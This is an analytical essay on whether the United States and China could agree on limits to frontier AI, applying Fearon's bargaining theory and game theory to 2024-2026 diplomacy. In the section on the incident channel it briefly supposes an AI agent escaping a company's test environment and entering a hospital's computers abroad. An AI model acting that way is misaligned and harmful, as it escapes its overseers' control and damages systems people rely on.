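# Whether any limits on frontier AI would leave both the United States and China better off than racing

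## What a zone of possible agreement is and what can empty it

In the study of negotiation, a zone of possible agreement is the set of terms that two parties would each prefer to having no agreement. If the seller of a used car will take no less than $5,000 and the buyer will pay up to $5,600, the zone is $600 wide, and any price inside it leaves both better off than walking away. If the buyer will pay only $4,500, the zone is empty because no price suits both of them.

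Governments face the same question when they consider limits on a technology they compete over. Frontier AI means the most capable AI models at a given time and the work of building stronger ones. That work depends on compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run models. Some researchers fear a loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that is causing serious harm. Others worry more that a rival country will have the most powerful systems first.

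Whether frontier AI is limited depends mostly on the United States and China. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how states could restrain advanced AI, describes them as the dominant actors in both AI development and geopolitics. A draft treaty against building AI far beyond human ability, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would make the two countries the first members of its governing council. If they have no zone of possible agreement, an agreement among other countries would leave most frontier development unrestricted.

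A party's no-agreement outcome is what it expects to happen without a deal. Its reservation value is the worst deal it would still accept. The no-agreement outcome determines the reservation value, because the better a government expects to do without a deal, the more it will demand from one.

If the two countries reach no agreement on frontier AI, the usual forecast is that they will keep racing, each trying to build stronger systems before the other. Some writers dispute this. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) finds that China is not obviously behaving, at least in public, as if it wants to beat the United States to superintelligence. It also cites American permission for sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China as a sign that Washington has not raced consistently either. But it warns that China may feel compelled to race if talk of a race takes hold. A government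 that expects a slow race will concede less to avoid it than one that expects a fast race.

### An example with numbers

Suppose the whole advantage at stake is worth 100 points. If the two countries race, the one now leading wins it with probability 0.6 and the follower with probability 0.4. Each loses 10 points by racing, whoever wins.

The leader expects 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50 points from racing, so it will accept any deal that gives it at least 50. The follower expects 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30 points, so it will accept any deal that leaves it at least 30, which means the leader can get up to 70. The zone of possible agreement therefore runs from 50 to 70 points for the leader. It is 20 points wide because racing would use up 20 points of the 100-point prize, 10 for each side, and a deal lets the two sides divide those points instead.

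| Case | Least the leader accepts | Largest leader's share the follower accepts | Zone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 50 | 70 | 50 to 70 |
| Both agree that the leader's chance is 0.8 | 70 | 90 | 70 to 90 |
| Racing costs each side 20 | 40 | 80 | 40 to 80 |
| Racing brings each side a net gain of 10 | 70 | 50 | Empty |

When one side grows stronger and both sides recognise it, the zone of possible agreement moves but doesn't narrow. The stronger side gets better terms, and a deal remains as possible as before. The losses from racing determine how wide the zone is.

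A country can't hand over 60 percent of a lead in AI, so an agreement divides the prize through what it permits. A freeze on compute at present levels would preserve most of the leader's advantage and so give the leader a high share, while equal ceilings for both countries would bring that share closer to 50 percent. The same arithmetic applies to every kind of limit, from a shared safety standard to a pause (a temporary stop to building more capable models). But each limit has its own prize, odds and costs, so a zone of possible agreement can exist for one limit and not for another.

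### Why a costly contest leaves room for a deal

The reasoning comes from the political scientist James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). Fearon argued that whatever settlement a war produces, both sides would have done better to adopt it at the start and skip the fighting. Scholars commonly held that two rational states could fight because each expected to gain more than it lost, but that doesn't by itself explain why they fail to reach the settlement without a war.

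Fearon's model puts the disputed issue on a line from 0 to 1, with state A preferring outcomes near 1 and state B preferring outcomes near 0. State A wins a war with probability *p*, and the costs of fighting are *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub>. War is then worth *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> to A and 1 − *p* − *c*<sub>B</sub> to B. Both prefer any settlement between *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> and *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub> to war, and Fearon calls this interval the bargaining range. Its width is *c*<sub>A</sub> + *c*<sub>B</sub>, which is positive as long as fighting costs anything. In his example, two players can split $100 or pay $20 each to fight for it at even odds. Fighting is worth $30 to each, so both prefer any split that gives each of them between $31 and $69. If the players dislike risk, the range is wider, and it exists even when fighting is free.

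Fearon concluded that rational states do not face deadlock over war, meaning a dispute in which no settlement exists that both prefer to fighting. But the zone of such settlements can be narrow, because he measures costs against the value of winning. If the prize in the example rises from 100 points to 1,000 and the cost of racing stays at 10, the zone runs from 590 to 610, which is 2 percent of the prize instead of 20 percent. People who think advanced AI will settle the balance of world power should therefore expect a narrow zone unless they also think racing is very dangerous.

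Applying the argument about war to a technology race raises a larger difficulty. Fearon could assume that fighting harms both sides on balance, but work on frontier AI also yields products, profits and scientific results, some of which a limit would give up. The 10 points in the example are a net loss, after subtracting whatever racing brings in apart from the prize. If racing instead brings each side a net gain of 10, the leader demands at least 70 and the follower concedes at most 50, so the two sides are deadlocked again.

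Racing can also do harm that does not show up in either side's budget, however. Fearon's later article *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (2018) models states that arm to deter each other. Arming lowers the value a state places on living with the status quo, which affects its rival's security and feeds back into the competition. If AI competition works similarly, a government that counts only its own spending will underestimate how much the race harms it. The net effect of racing on each side is probably the most important number in the example, and it has to be estimated from evidence.

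### The premises

The result depends on premises, most of which Fearon states himself. One is that the sides agree on the odds. Under what scholars call mutual optimism, each side rates its own chance of winning highly. If the two estimates add up to more than 1.2, the sides' minimum demands add up to more than 100 and the zone is empty. Another premise is that the prize can be divided. If one side must have all of it, the only possible shares are 0 and 100, and neither lies between 50 and 70. Fearon doubts that indivisibility often rules out a deal, because states can add payments, bring in other issues or draw lots.

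The terms must also be enforceable. If one side will later have both the reason and the power to break a deal, the other side will not sign it, even though the zone still exists. Fearon calls this a commitment problem. Each side must also care about its own share. If each valued only its margin over the other, the 10 points that each saves would cancel out, and the zone would shrink to a single point at 60.

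Fearon also assumes that leaders do not prefer a gamble to a guaranteed share with the same expected value. He compares leaders who do to compulsive gamblers and names Hitler as a possible example. The assumption is more doubtful for a technology race than for a war, because a leader who loses a war may lose office or territory, while one who loses a race may expect only to be behind, and so may be more willing to gamble.

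### Whose preferences count

The model treats a state as one rational actor. Fearon acknowledges that this is a simplification, because leaders may enjoy the benefits of a war while soldiers and citizens suffer the harm. Whether a deal happens depends on the reservation values of the leaders who can accept or refuse it, and those values depend on how the leaders see the world. Citizens, companies and armed forces affect these values to the extent that leaders give weight to their interests or need their consent.

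*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), shows why perception matters. In his chapter, Fearon argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people across most tasks, would not free any country from its vulnerability to nuclear attack. A country with nuclear weapons could still resist coercion on matters it considered vital, so getting to AGI first would give limited leverage over the United States or China. If Fearon is right, winning the race is worth less than many advocates of racing suppose, but a president or general secretary who disagrees with him will still bargain as if it were worth more. The editors draw the same lesson from the chapter by Karl Mueller, a strategist who writes on attacks against AGI projects. They conclude that stability depends on what decision-makers believe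 about the technology, whatever its real capabilities.

So a limit could leave both countries better off than racing and still lie outside the zone because a leader misjudges the race. A leader can also err in the other direction. Fearon offers no considered view on AI systems that act on their own to threaten security, so his low estimate of the prize leaves out one of the main possible harms. Leaders who take that danger seriously will accept worse terms than his analysis alone suggests.

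Fearon does think the United States and China might share a narrower interest in containing AI-assisted chemical and biological engineering, much as the United States and the Soviet Union came to share an interest in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. Such a limit would do little to weaken either country against the other, but Fearon expects it to be hard to monitor because the same science has enormous peaceful uses.

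### Three questions that are easy to confuse

Arguments about an AI agreement often conflate whether a zone of possible agreement exists, whether the two governments can find it, and whether they would keep a deal inside it, though these questions can have different answers. Whether a zone exists depends only on the governments' reservation values. In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998), Fearon separates the other two questions into a bargaining problem, in which states choose among deals that they all prefer to no deal but rank differently, and an enforcement problem, in which each state is tempted to cheat on the deal they chose.

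Two rational governments can fail to find the zone even when it is wide. Suppose the leader does not know whether the follower would lose 10 points by racing or only 2. A follower that would lose 2 expects 38 points from racing and accepts a leader's share of up to 62, while one that would lose 10 accepts up to 70, so a zone exists in either case. The leader makes one take-it-or-leave-it offer. If it asks for 62, either follower accepts. If it asks for 70, the follower that would lose 10 accepts, but the one that would lose 2 races, and a race is worth 50 to the leader. Asking for 70 has the higher expected value whenever the leader puts the chance of the smaller loss below 40 percent. At 30 percent, the leader expects 64 points from asking for 70, so it knowingly accepts a 30 percent chance of a race that neither side needed.

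The leader would learn nothing by asking the follower about its cost of racing, because a follower of either kind gains by claiming the lower figure. Fearon finds the same problem in the diplomacy of July 1914. The German secretary of state wrote that there was sure to be "some blustering in St. Petersburg". Three days later, Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia could not tolerate military measures against Serbia, but the warning had little effect in Berlin. Costly signals, such as mobilising troops, are easier to believe, but they can raise the danger they are meant to avert.

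Even a good account of these obstacles does not predict particular cases well. In *War Is in the Error Term* (1999), Erik Gartzke replied to Fearon that his conditions are necessary for conflict but not sufficient, so explaining why only some disputes end in war is almost like explaining a coin toss. The objection does not undermine the idea of a bargaining range, but it is a reason to doubt confident forecasts of agreement or failure based on the width of the zone.

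A deal that both sides want and have found can still collapse. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) argues that mutual restraint on AI benefits both countries, but that an agreement holds only while each has time to respond to a secret advance by the other. A forum post, *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, applies Fearon's mechanisms to the same competition and likewise gives most weight to commitment problems.

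An agreement that both sides expect to last for decades is easier to enforce but harder to reach. Political scientists had long held that states which value the future highly cooperate more easily, because they fear retaliation for cheating. Fearon shows that such states also have more reason to hold out for better terms. Suppose that the shares in the example arrive every year, and that the leader insists on 68 while the follower insists on terms that give the leader 52. The 16 points a year in dispute are worth 16 / 0.2 = 80 points to a government that discounts the future at 20 percent a year, and 16 / 0.05 = 320 to one that discounts it at 5 percent.

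The same article cautions against reading too much into an absence of negotiations, because states that expect any deal to be unenforceable have no incentive to bargain seriously. A lack of serious talks between Washington and Beijing would therefore be weak evidence that the zone is empty, since they might want the same limit but see no way to enforce it.

### The limits of better search

Mediators, systematic methods for exploring terms and AI negotiating aids all help with finding a deal, but none of them can find one if the zone is empty. If the leader will take no less than 70 and the follower will concede no more than 50, no number satisfies both. A mediator may do better by adding other issues to the package, such as access to chips or relief from tariffs, which is known as linkage. But the zone for the larger package may also be empty.

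Experimental evidence suggests that a better search for deals has limits even where a zone of possible agreement exists. Hale and Gratch (2026), in *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, had 164 people play a seller in a dispute over a basketball jersey, with a language model as the buyer. Each pair had an AI mediator, a novice human mediator or no mediator. The mediators could see both sides' stated priorities, which no mediator between Washington and Beijing would be able to do. The AI proposed trade-offs at 38 percent of its opportunities to speak, against 7 percent for the humans. It also seemed to raise the joint score where the two sides' priorities differed most, although that result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (*p* = 0.056).

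The AI mediator had no clear effect on whether people settled. Talks ended in a walkout in 47 percent of disputes with the AI mediator, 54 percent with no mediator and 58 percent with a human one, differences that chance could easily produce in groups of 50 to 59. Walking away scored zero for both sides, so on paper almost every pair had a better deal available. Perhaps the mediators failed to get people to a deal they wanted. Or perhaps some sellers were angry enough to prefer no deal, in which case there was no zone of possible agreement, despite the scoring. An outside observer cannot easily tell which explanation is right, and the same difficulty arises with governments.

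The one exception is an aid that changes beliefs about odds, costs and dangers. Reservation values rest on those beliefs, so changing them can open a zone where none existed. Fearon gives examples from environmental diplomacy, such as the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer and the 1979 convention on air pollution that crosses borders, where new ideas and wider scientific agreement helped leaders see gains from cooperation that they had not seen before. In the example, two governments that each expect a net gain of 10 from racing have an empty zone. An analysis that persuades both to expect a net loss of 10 instead opens a zone from 50 to 70.

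A mediator who corrects mistaken beliefs can open a zone of possible agreement only if those beliefs were what emptied it. This won't help with a government that understands the race correctly and still prefers it. The record is also discouraging when the belief is about relative strength. Fearon wrote in 1995 that he knew of no clear case in which leaders in a crisis lowered their estimate of their own chances because the other side stood firm.

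If the two sides disagree because the subject is complicated and they reason differently about the same facts, better analysis could help a great deal. If they disagree because each has secrets, someone must disclose them, and disclosure can hurt the side that makes it. Japan in 1904 had good grounds to think it could fight Russia on even terms, but explaining how it planned to win might have spoiled the plan. Russian leaders would also have had little reason to believe the explanation, and an American or Chinese government would have just as little reason to trust an analysis from its rival's AI system.

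Better information can also make a deal harder. Suppose a new assessment convinces only the leader that its chance of winning is 0.8. The leader now demands at least 70. The follower still puts that chance at 0.6 and will concede no more than 70, so the zone, which was 20 points wide, shrinks to the single value of 70.

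## Which limits are under discussion and what the two governments have accepted so far

Limits on frontier AI range from a promise to phone a rival government when a system malfunctions to a promise never to build a system far more capable than people. A government gives up almost nothing by making the first promise, but with the second it could give up everything it hoped to gain by racing. A forecast that Washington and Beijing can or can't agree "on AI" therefore means little unless the forecaster names the limit.

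### Seven kinds of limit

The main proposals run roughly from those that ask least of a government to those that ask most.

| Limit | What each government would do |
|---|---|
| Incident alerts | Tell the other when an AI system causes or threatens serious harm across borders |
| Keeping powerful models from non-state groups | Stop criminals and terrorists from getting models that would help them mount cyberattacks or make weapons |
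| Human control of weapons | Leave certain military decisions to people, above all the decision to use nuclear weapons |
| Testing before release | Make developers check new models for dangerous abilities before the public can use them |
| Pacing | Slow frontier development deliberately without stopping it |
| Verified pause | Stop building more capable models for a time, while each side checks that the other has stopped |
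| Ban on superintelligence | Forbid AI far beyond human ability, with no fixed end date |

A country could accept the first four limits and still train the strongest model its compute allows. These limits make a race less dangerous without determining who wins, although strict testing would also slow it. Pacing, a pause and a ban restrict the race directly, so they affect what a country would gain by winning.

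A strict rule against letting powerful models reach non-state groups would require a bigger change from Chinese companies than from American ones. The leading American companies already keep the weights of their best models, the files needed to run them, private, and would have to guard them better. Many Chinese developers publish their weights so that anyone can download and run their models. They would have to stop doing this for powerful models, although it has given them much of their reach abroad.

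Each limit also has weak and strong versions. Two governments that exchange information on testing methods give up very little, but a government that let the other's inspectors decide whether a model could go on sale would give up more than many versions of pacing would require. "Human control" can likewise cover only the launch of nuclear weapons, or extend to every drone that picks its own target.

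Since September 2026 the Trump administration has used "super intelligence", or SI, as its name for all AI. Official American texts about SI therefore refer to AI in general, not to superintelligence in the sense used in the last row of the table. Neither government has endorsed a ban on superintelligence in that narrower sense.

### The 2024 talks and the statement on nuclear weapons

The two governments held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, mainly about military uses. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes the meeting as a mismatch because the United States sent technical experts, led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, while China sent political and foreign-policy officials.

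The main result came in November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima. The White House announced that they had affirmed the need "to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", and China's official summary of the meeting included the same point.

It was the first limit on AI that both leaders had endorsed, and it required little change from either. The United States had already promised in its 2022 nuclear policy to keep a person involved in every action critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons, and no Chinese official had argued for handing that decision to a machine. The statement also left governments free to use AI in early warning, intelligence and advice to commanders, any of which could mislead the person who makes the decision. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, a May 2026 newsletter on Chinese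 AI safety, reports that Sun Chenghao, a security scholar at Tsinghua University, considers a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic and wants the two countries to agree on specific red lines instead. He also wants Britain, France and Russia to join the understanding.

After Lima, the two governments held no formal talks on AI risks until 2026.

### Beijing, May 2026

Donald Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. Four days after he left, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said the two presidents had held "constructive exchanges" on AI and agreed to a dialogue between their governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The announcement gave no agenda.

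American and Chinese officials had described different purposes for the talks. Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said they would be "aimed at halting proliferation of powerful AI models" to non-state groups. China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, had said before the summit that the two countries should "check brakes before setting off", which sounds closer to testing before release. Bessent expected the talks to start within four to eight weeks. Beijing did not confirm that schedule, and the talks started about four months later.

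The negotiators changed as well. Diplomacy and scientific exchange had shaped the 2024 talks, but trade negotiators now coordinated AI discussions for both governments, according to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai. According to the analysis, this was a practical choice because the trade teams met often and had a stable channel, and the dialogue is likely to lean towards trade questions such as export controls. Trade teams can offer concessions on other goods, but they have less authority over weapons and probably know less about testing models.

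### Washington, September 2026

During consultations in the United States shortly before Xi's state visit, the trade teams held what China's commerce ministry called the "first dialogue on AI" under the two countries' trade mechanism (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Bessent used the pre-summit meetings to work on a channel for reporting AI incidents (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

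Trump then lowered expectations. On 24 September, the day he received Xi in the Oval Office, he wrote that AI would be a big topic but that "I want to leave it exactly where it is", and added, "That is China's position also" (Political Wire, *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026). Xi's remarks that day make the claim about China doubtful, because he called for safeguards and for keeping AI under human control (The Business Times, *‘Under human control’*, 2026).

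Within two days both governments had announced an agreement. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), an article on the site ChinaTechNews, quotes both official texts, which match almost phrase for phrase.

| | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to SI" | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to AI" |
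| Next session | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incidents | "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

The two texts are similar enough to suggest that officials negotiated the language line by line, so the dialogue and the channel are probably the best-documented terms the two governments have accepted. The texts differ slightly on the date, since "by November" allows an earlier session than "in November" does.

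CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported that the White House said the two leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", but the Chinese text uses "AI" throughout. The name itself is unimportant, but the discrepancy is a reason for caution wherever only one government's account of an agreement is available.

Berkowitz found it unclear what kind of incident would justify using the incident channel and what notice each government would owe the other. If an AI agent escaped from a company's test environment and entered a hospital's computers in the other country, either government could, under the published terms, say that this was or wasn't an incident, and could report it within an hour or a month.

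The summit also produced a promise to speed up work on military crisis communications. CBS News said the overall results fell short of a major breakthrough, though analysts valued the new working groups as a way to keep disputes from escalating.

### Shenzhen, November 2026

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to use their next meeting to compare their methods for "evaluating and testing advanced models" ahead of release and for making sure that people stay in charge of the technology, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This put pre-release testing on the agenda in its weakest form, in which experts compare methods and neither government has to act on the results.

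Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. The next day Bessent told the broadcaster CNBC that they had reached an understanding on military AI. He described it in three ways, which AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes:

- "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes"
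- AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions"
- "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved"

These are three different limits. The first would cover a drone that chooses its own target in a skirmish. The second would cover only major actions, but for their full duration. The third would require a person's involvement at the launch of a major operation and leave everything afterwards to machines. A military planner could comply with the third while routinely breaking the first. None of the three specifies whether a person must approve each strike or only supervise a system that carries out many.

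The wording also comes only from the American side. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that Xi, in Shenzhen, asked for the two countries to address AI's security risks and keep the technology under human control. His request is compatible with Bessent's account but doesn't commit China to any of Bessent's three versions. The understanding extends the Lima statement from nuclear weapons to other forces, but the evidence for it is weaker, because both governments put the Lima statement in writing.

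Some reports went further and said the leaders had agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) traces the phrase to an interview Trump gave to NBC. It quotes him as saying "We think it's good to have at least minimum guardrails" and "we didn't get into the definition". The article gives the undefined term as superintelligence in its summary but as "minimum" further down.

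The wording of the quotation is also uncertain, because BigGo appears to have translated Trump's remarks back into English from another language. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) quotes Trump in Shenzhen describing a "very lopsided relationship" and China's "insatiable appetite" for farm goods, while BigGo's version has "very unbalanced" and "limitless demand". Trump probably did say in the interview that he supported some guardrails, but he didn't define them and no Chinese text matches his remark, so it is much weaker evidence of an agreed term than the September announcements. On the same day, he told the APEC leaders that the United States opposed global regulation of AI.

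It is unclear whether the dialogue met in November. Bessent had said that the Shenzhen summit would "advance" it, which could mean a session of officials or only a conversation between the presidents. Five days after the summit, a Caixin column by Gilad Abiri, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), carried a caption that still gave November as the date of the next session. The caption may only repeat the September terms, so it is weak evidence that no session had taken place. Neither government is known to have published a result. Abiri proposed that the two sides next discuss what developers must do before they release a system.

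### What the governments have refused or left conditional

The record on pacing and a pause contains remarks but no negotiations. Bessent said in September that the United States could not pause because China would not. Trump explained his reluctance to add guardrails that month by saying he wanted to preserve American leadership.

Taken literally, Bessent's reason describes a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers mutual restraint above all but will race if it expects the other to race. Convincing evidence that China would stop could then change the American position. Such evidence would not address Trump's reason, because a pause could threaten America's lead even if China fully complied. If Trump means what he said, the two countries are closer to deadlock on any limit that would narrow that lead.

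Bessent's later remarks fit Trump's reason better than his own earlier one. In November he argued that American companies needed to stay ahead because their lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using. That belief would give him grounds to refuse a pause whatever China does. He might still accept a freeze that locked in the American lead, but Beijing would find such a freeze hard to accept for the same reason.

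Xi has spoken more warmly of safeguards than Trump has, but he has not publicly offered to slow Chinese development. Chinese scholars have been more specific about terms. Their views are not government policy, though *China-US launch AI dialogue* notes that they help shape the debate inside China. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University wants any exchange on incidents and model testing to be reciprocal. She writes that China would not accept "being folded passively" into risk assessments or compliance rules defined by the United States alone. She would limit cooperation to high-risk matters such as cyberattacks, loss of control and nuclear command, and she opposes using AI security as a general justification for restricting open-source models or cloud services. She also wants Global South countries to take part.

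The condition of reciprocity is easy to meet for incident alerts, since each side can promise to alert the other. It is harder to meet for testing, because the United States would have to show Chinese experts some of how it evaluates its best models. The condition on open-source models conflicts with the purpose that Bessent gave for the talks in May, which was to keep powerful models from criminals. To do that, the two governments have to decide what to do about models that anyone can download, and Brookings lists open-source policy among the questions they have yet to address.

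Xiao Qian, also of Tsinghua University, calls a sweeping framework for cooperation "unrealistic" and prefers to work on narrow subjects where the two countries clearly share the risks. Her examples include technical exchanges on safety evaluation, joint exercises and channels for reporting incidents. None of the Chinese scholars whom the newsletter surveys proposes pacing or a pause. American critics of a pause often assume that Beijing would have to be persuaded not to race. These writings are not evidence for or against that assumption, because a pause is not among the topics they cover.

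### How much a signature or a refusal proves

A term that both governments have signed is direct evidence of a zone of possible agreement on that term. It is much weaker evidence about other terms, because a government with no interest in restraint will still sign something that requires it to give up nothing and makes its leader look responsible.

Signing an incident channel is only weak evidence that a government would accept a verified pause. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an observer starts with a 20 percent chance that a government would accept a verified pause on reasonable terms. A government that would accept one signs an incident channel 95 percent of the time, and one that wouldn't signs it 85 percent of the time. After the government signs, the observer's estimate should rise to only about 22 percent.

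Public refusals are nearly as uninformative, because a government that would accept a pause may refuse one publicly to get better terms. If such a government publicly refuses 80 percent of the time, and one that opposes a pause always does, a refusal lowers the estimated probability that a government would accept a pause from 20 percent to about 17 percent. In a September post, Trump said he wanted to leave AI exactly where it was, and two days later his administration announced a dialogue and an incident channel. Either the post was a bargaining stance, or he did not count talks and a telephone line as a change. The second reading seems more likely, and it would mean that he gave up nothing he cared about by agreeing to the September terms.

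Bessent also said that the Shenzhen understanding had "nothing to do with competition", and that the contest for AI supremacy would not affect it. He meant this as reassurance, but it also explains why the two sides could agree. Neither expected to lose ground on the terms they have accepted.

#### The call that Beijing declined

An agreed communication channel is useful only if both sides answer calls on it. The American and Chinese militaries set up a defence telephone link in 2008. On 4 February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence ministers. China refused, and its defence ministry later said the American action had not created a proper atmosphere for talks.

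The refusal fits a wider pattern. In August 2022 China had suspended several military channels to protest against a visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House of Representatives. Biden and Xi agreed to restore them in November 2023. American officials tend to regard crisis communication as a safety measure that should be most reliable when relations are worst. Chinese leaders have treated it at least partly as a benefit they can withdraw when the other side misbehaves. The two governments can therefore disagree about when to use a channel even if both sincerely want one.

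One advantage of an AI incident channel over the military line is that the government whose system malfunctions has its own reason to call. Xiao warns that a government could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. If a Chinese system went out of control and damaged American networks, Beijing would want to tell Washington quickly, because silence could bring retaliation.

But a government that had launched the attack on purpose would also call and claim it was an accident. The American official who took the call would need evidence, such as technical logs, to tell an accident from a deliberate attack, and those logs could expose what the Chinese system could do and how its developers lost control of it. So each government will be most reluctant to share details about the incidents that reveal most about its frontier models. The September texts contain no agreed thresholds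 for reporting incidents. Such thresholds would help, because a government that had promised to report every incident of a certain kind would reveal less by making any one call.

#### The pledge on commercial cyber-theft

The telephone link was an easy promise to make, and it failed under pressure. In September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi made a more demanding one, announcing that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" to give its companies a commercial advantage. American officials had accused China of such theft for years, so keeping the pledge would have required a real change in Chinese behaviour.

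China's behaviour did change for a time. The security company FireEye reported in 2016 that intrusions by groups based in China had fallen sharply, but it dated the start of the decline to mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge. By then the United States had indicted five Chinese military officers for hacking, and Xi was bringing the armed forces under tighter control. In 2015 the Obama administration was also preparing sanctions, which gave Beijing a strong reason to sign the pledge whether or not it intended to keep it.

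The improvement did not last. By late 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the pledge, and prosecutors had charged two men with stealing commercial secrets in a campaign linked to China's Ministry of State Security. Beijing denied the accusations. By then the two countries were also in a trade war, and China had less to gain from American goodwill.

Optimists can fairly point out that a burdensome and hard-to-check promise coincided with two or three years of better conduct. Yet the case also shows that an agreement can reflect a temporary balance of threats. The prospect of sanctions lowered China's reservation value by making the outcome without an agreement worse, which opened a zone of possible agreement. As avoiding American penalties became less valuable to China, it had less reason to comply. The two governments also had no agreed way to establish who had carried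 out an intrusion, so each accusation led only to a denial.

The Shenzhen understanding has the same weakness. An outside observer can see a missile launch but not whether a person or a program chose the target, so a military that removed the person could deny it more easily than a hacker can deny a theft. The understanding therefore gives little reason to think that either leader has changed a military programme, though it shows, at least on Bessent's account, that both were willing to be associated with human control.

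Better evidence would come from a term that made a government do something it would otherwise avoid. Examples would be published thresholds for incident alerts, a first alert that embarrassed the country sending it, or an exchange of actual test results on an unreleased model. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Even the weaker kind of evidence is missing for pacing and a pause. Neither government is known to have sent the other a written proposal for either one, so the public refusals so far have not been responses to an actual offer.

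## What each side expects if both keep racing

The diplomatic record leaves open whether either government would accept pacing or a pause. We can also estimate what each would gain or lose by racing, which determines its reservation value, the least it would accept in a deal. Most writers do this with game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. They disagree about which game the two countries are playing, and in one of those games no deal would leave both better off than racing.

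### Four outcomes and three games

Suppose each government either advances at full speed or holds back. Each then faces four possible outcomes.

| Outcome | This government | Its rival |
|---|---|---|
| C (mutual restraint) | Holds back | Holds back |
| T (advancing alone) | Advances | Holds back |
| R (mutual racing) | Advances | Advances |
| S (holding back alone) | Holds back | Advances |

The game depends on how the government ranks them.

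| Game | Ranking | Is mutual restraint better than mutual racing? |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | T > C > R > S | Yes |
| Trust dilemma | C > T > R > S | Yes |
| Deadlock | T > R > C > S | No |

In a prisoner's dilemma, a government does better by advancing whether its rival advances or holds back. Two such governments will both race, although both would prefer mutual restraint. In a trust dilemma, a government wants to advance if its rival advances and hold back if its rival holds back. In deadlock, a government wants to advance in either case and prefers a race to mutual restraint.

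If the two countries will race without a deal, a zone of possible agreement exists when both prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing. Both have that preference in a prisoner's dilemma and in a trust dilemma. A deal needs penalties for cheating to last in a prisoner's dilemma, while in a trust dilemma it needs only good evidence that the other side is complying. Neither penalties nor evidence helps in a deadlock, because at least one side doesn't want the deal.

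Anyone who calls the AI race a prisoner's dilemma assumes that some limits would leave both countries better off than racing. People often use the label to argue the opposite. A forum post, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, quotes the commentator Hunter Ash, who wrote that "We cannot get out of this arms race even if we wanted to". If both countries did want to get out, such limits would exist, but the countries would lack a way to enforce a deal. To show that no such limits exist, Ash would need to show that at least one government would rather race than have both sides stop.

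These rankings apply to pacing, a verified pause and a ban on superintelligence. The two countries would keep racing after setting up an incident channel, so for that limit each government only has to prefer racing with the channel to racing without it.

### The dispute over which game it is

Much of this literature builds on *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. In their model, teams choose how much safety to give up for speed, and the winner's choice determines the chance of a disaster that ruins everyone. Teams are most tempted to cut corners when the race is close. Disaster is more likely when there are more teams or more hostility between them, and it can also be more likely when teams know more about each other's progress. Cutting corners can change who wins but adds nothing to the prize, so all the teams would be better off if all were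 careful.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report for the research organisation RAND, reached a similar result for two countries. Each country chooses either a baseline pace or an accelerated one that neglects safety, and exactly one of them builds AGI. When the advantage of being first exceeds the perceived risks of acceleration, both accelerate, though both would gain by slowing down together. When the risks are larger, they may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable. Because one country builds AGI in any case, acceleration again adds danger without increasing the two countries' combined winnings. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) also finds that conditions for cooperation could appear once a model includes cumulative risks such as misuse and misalignment.

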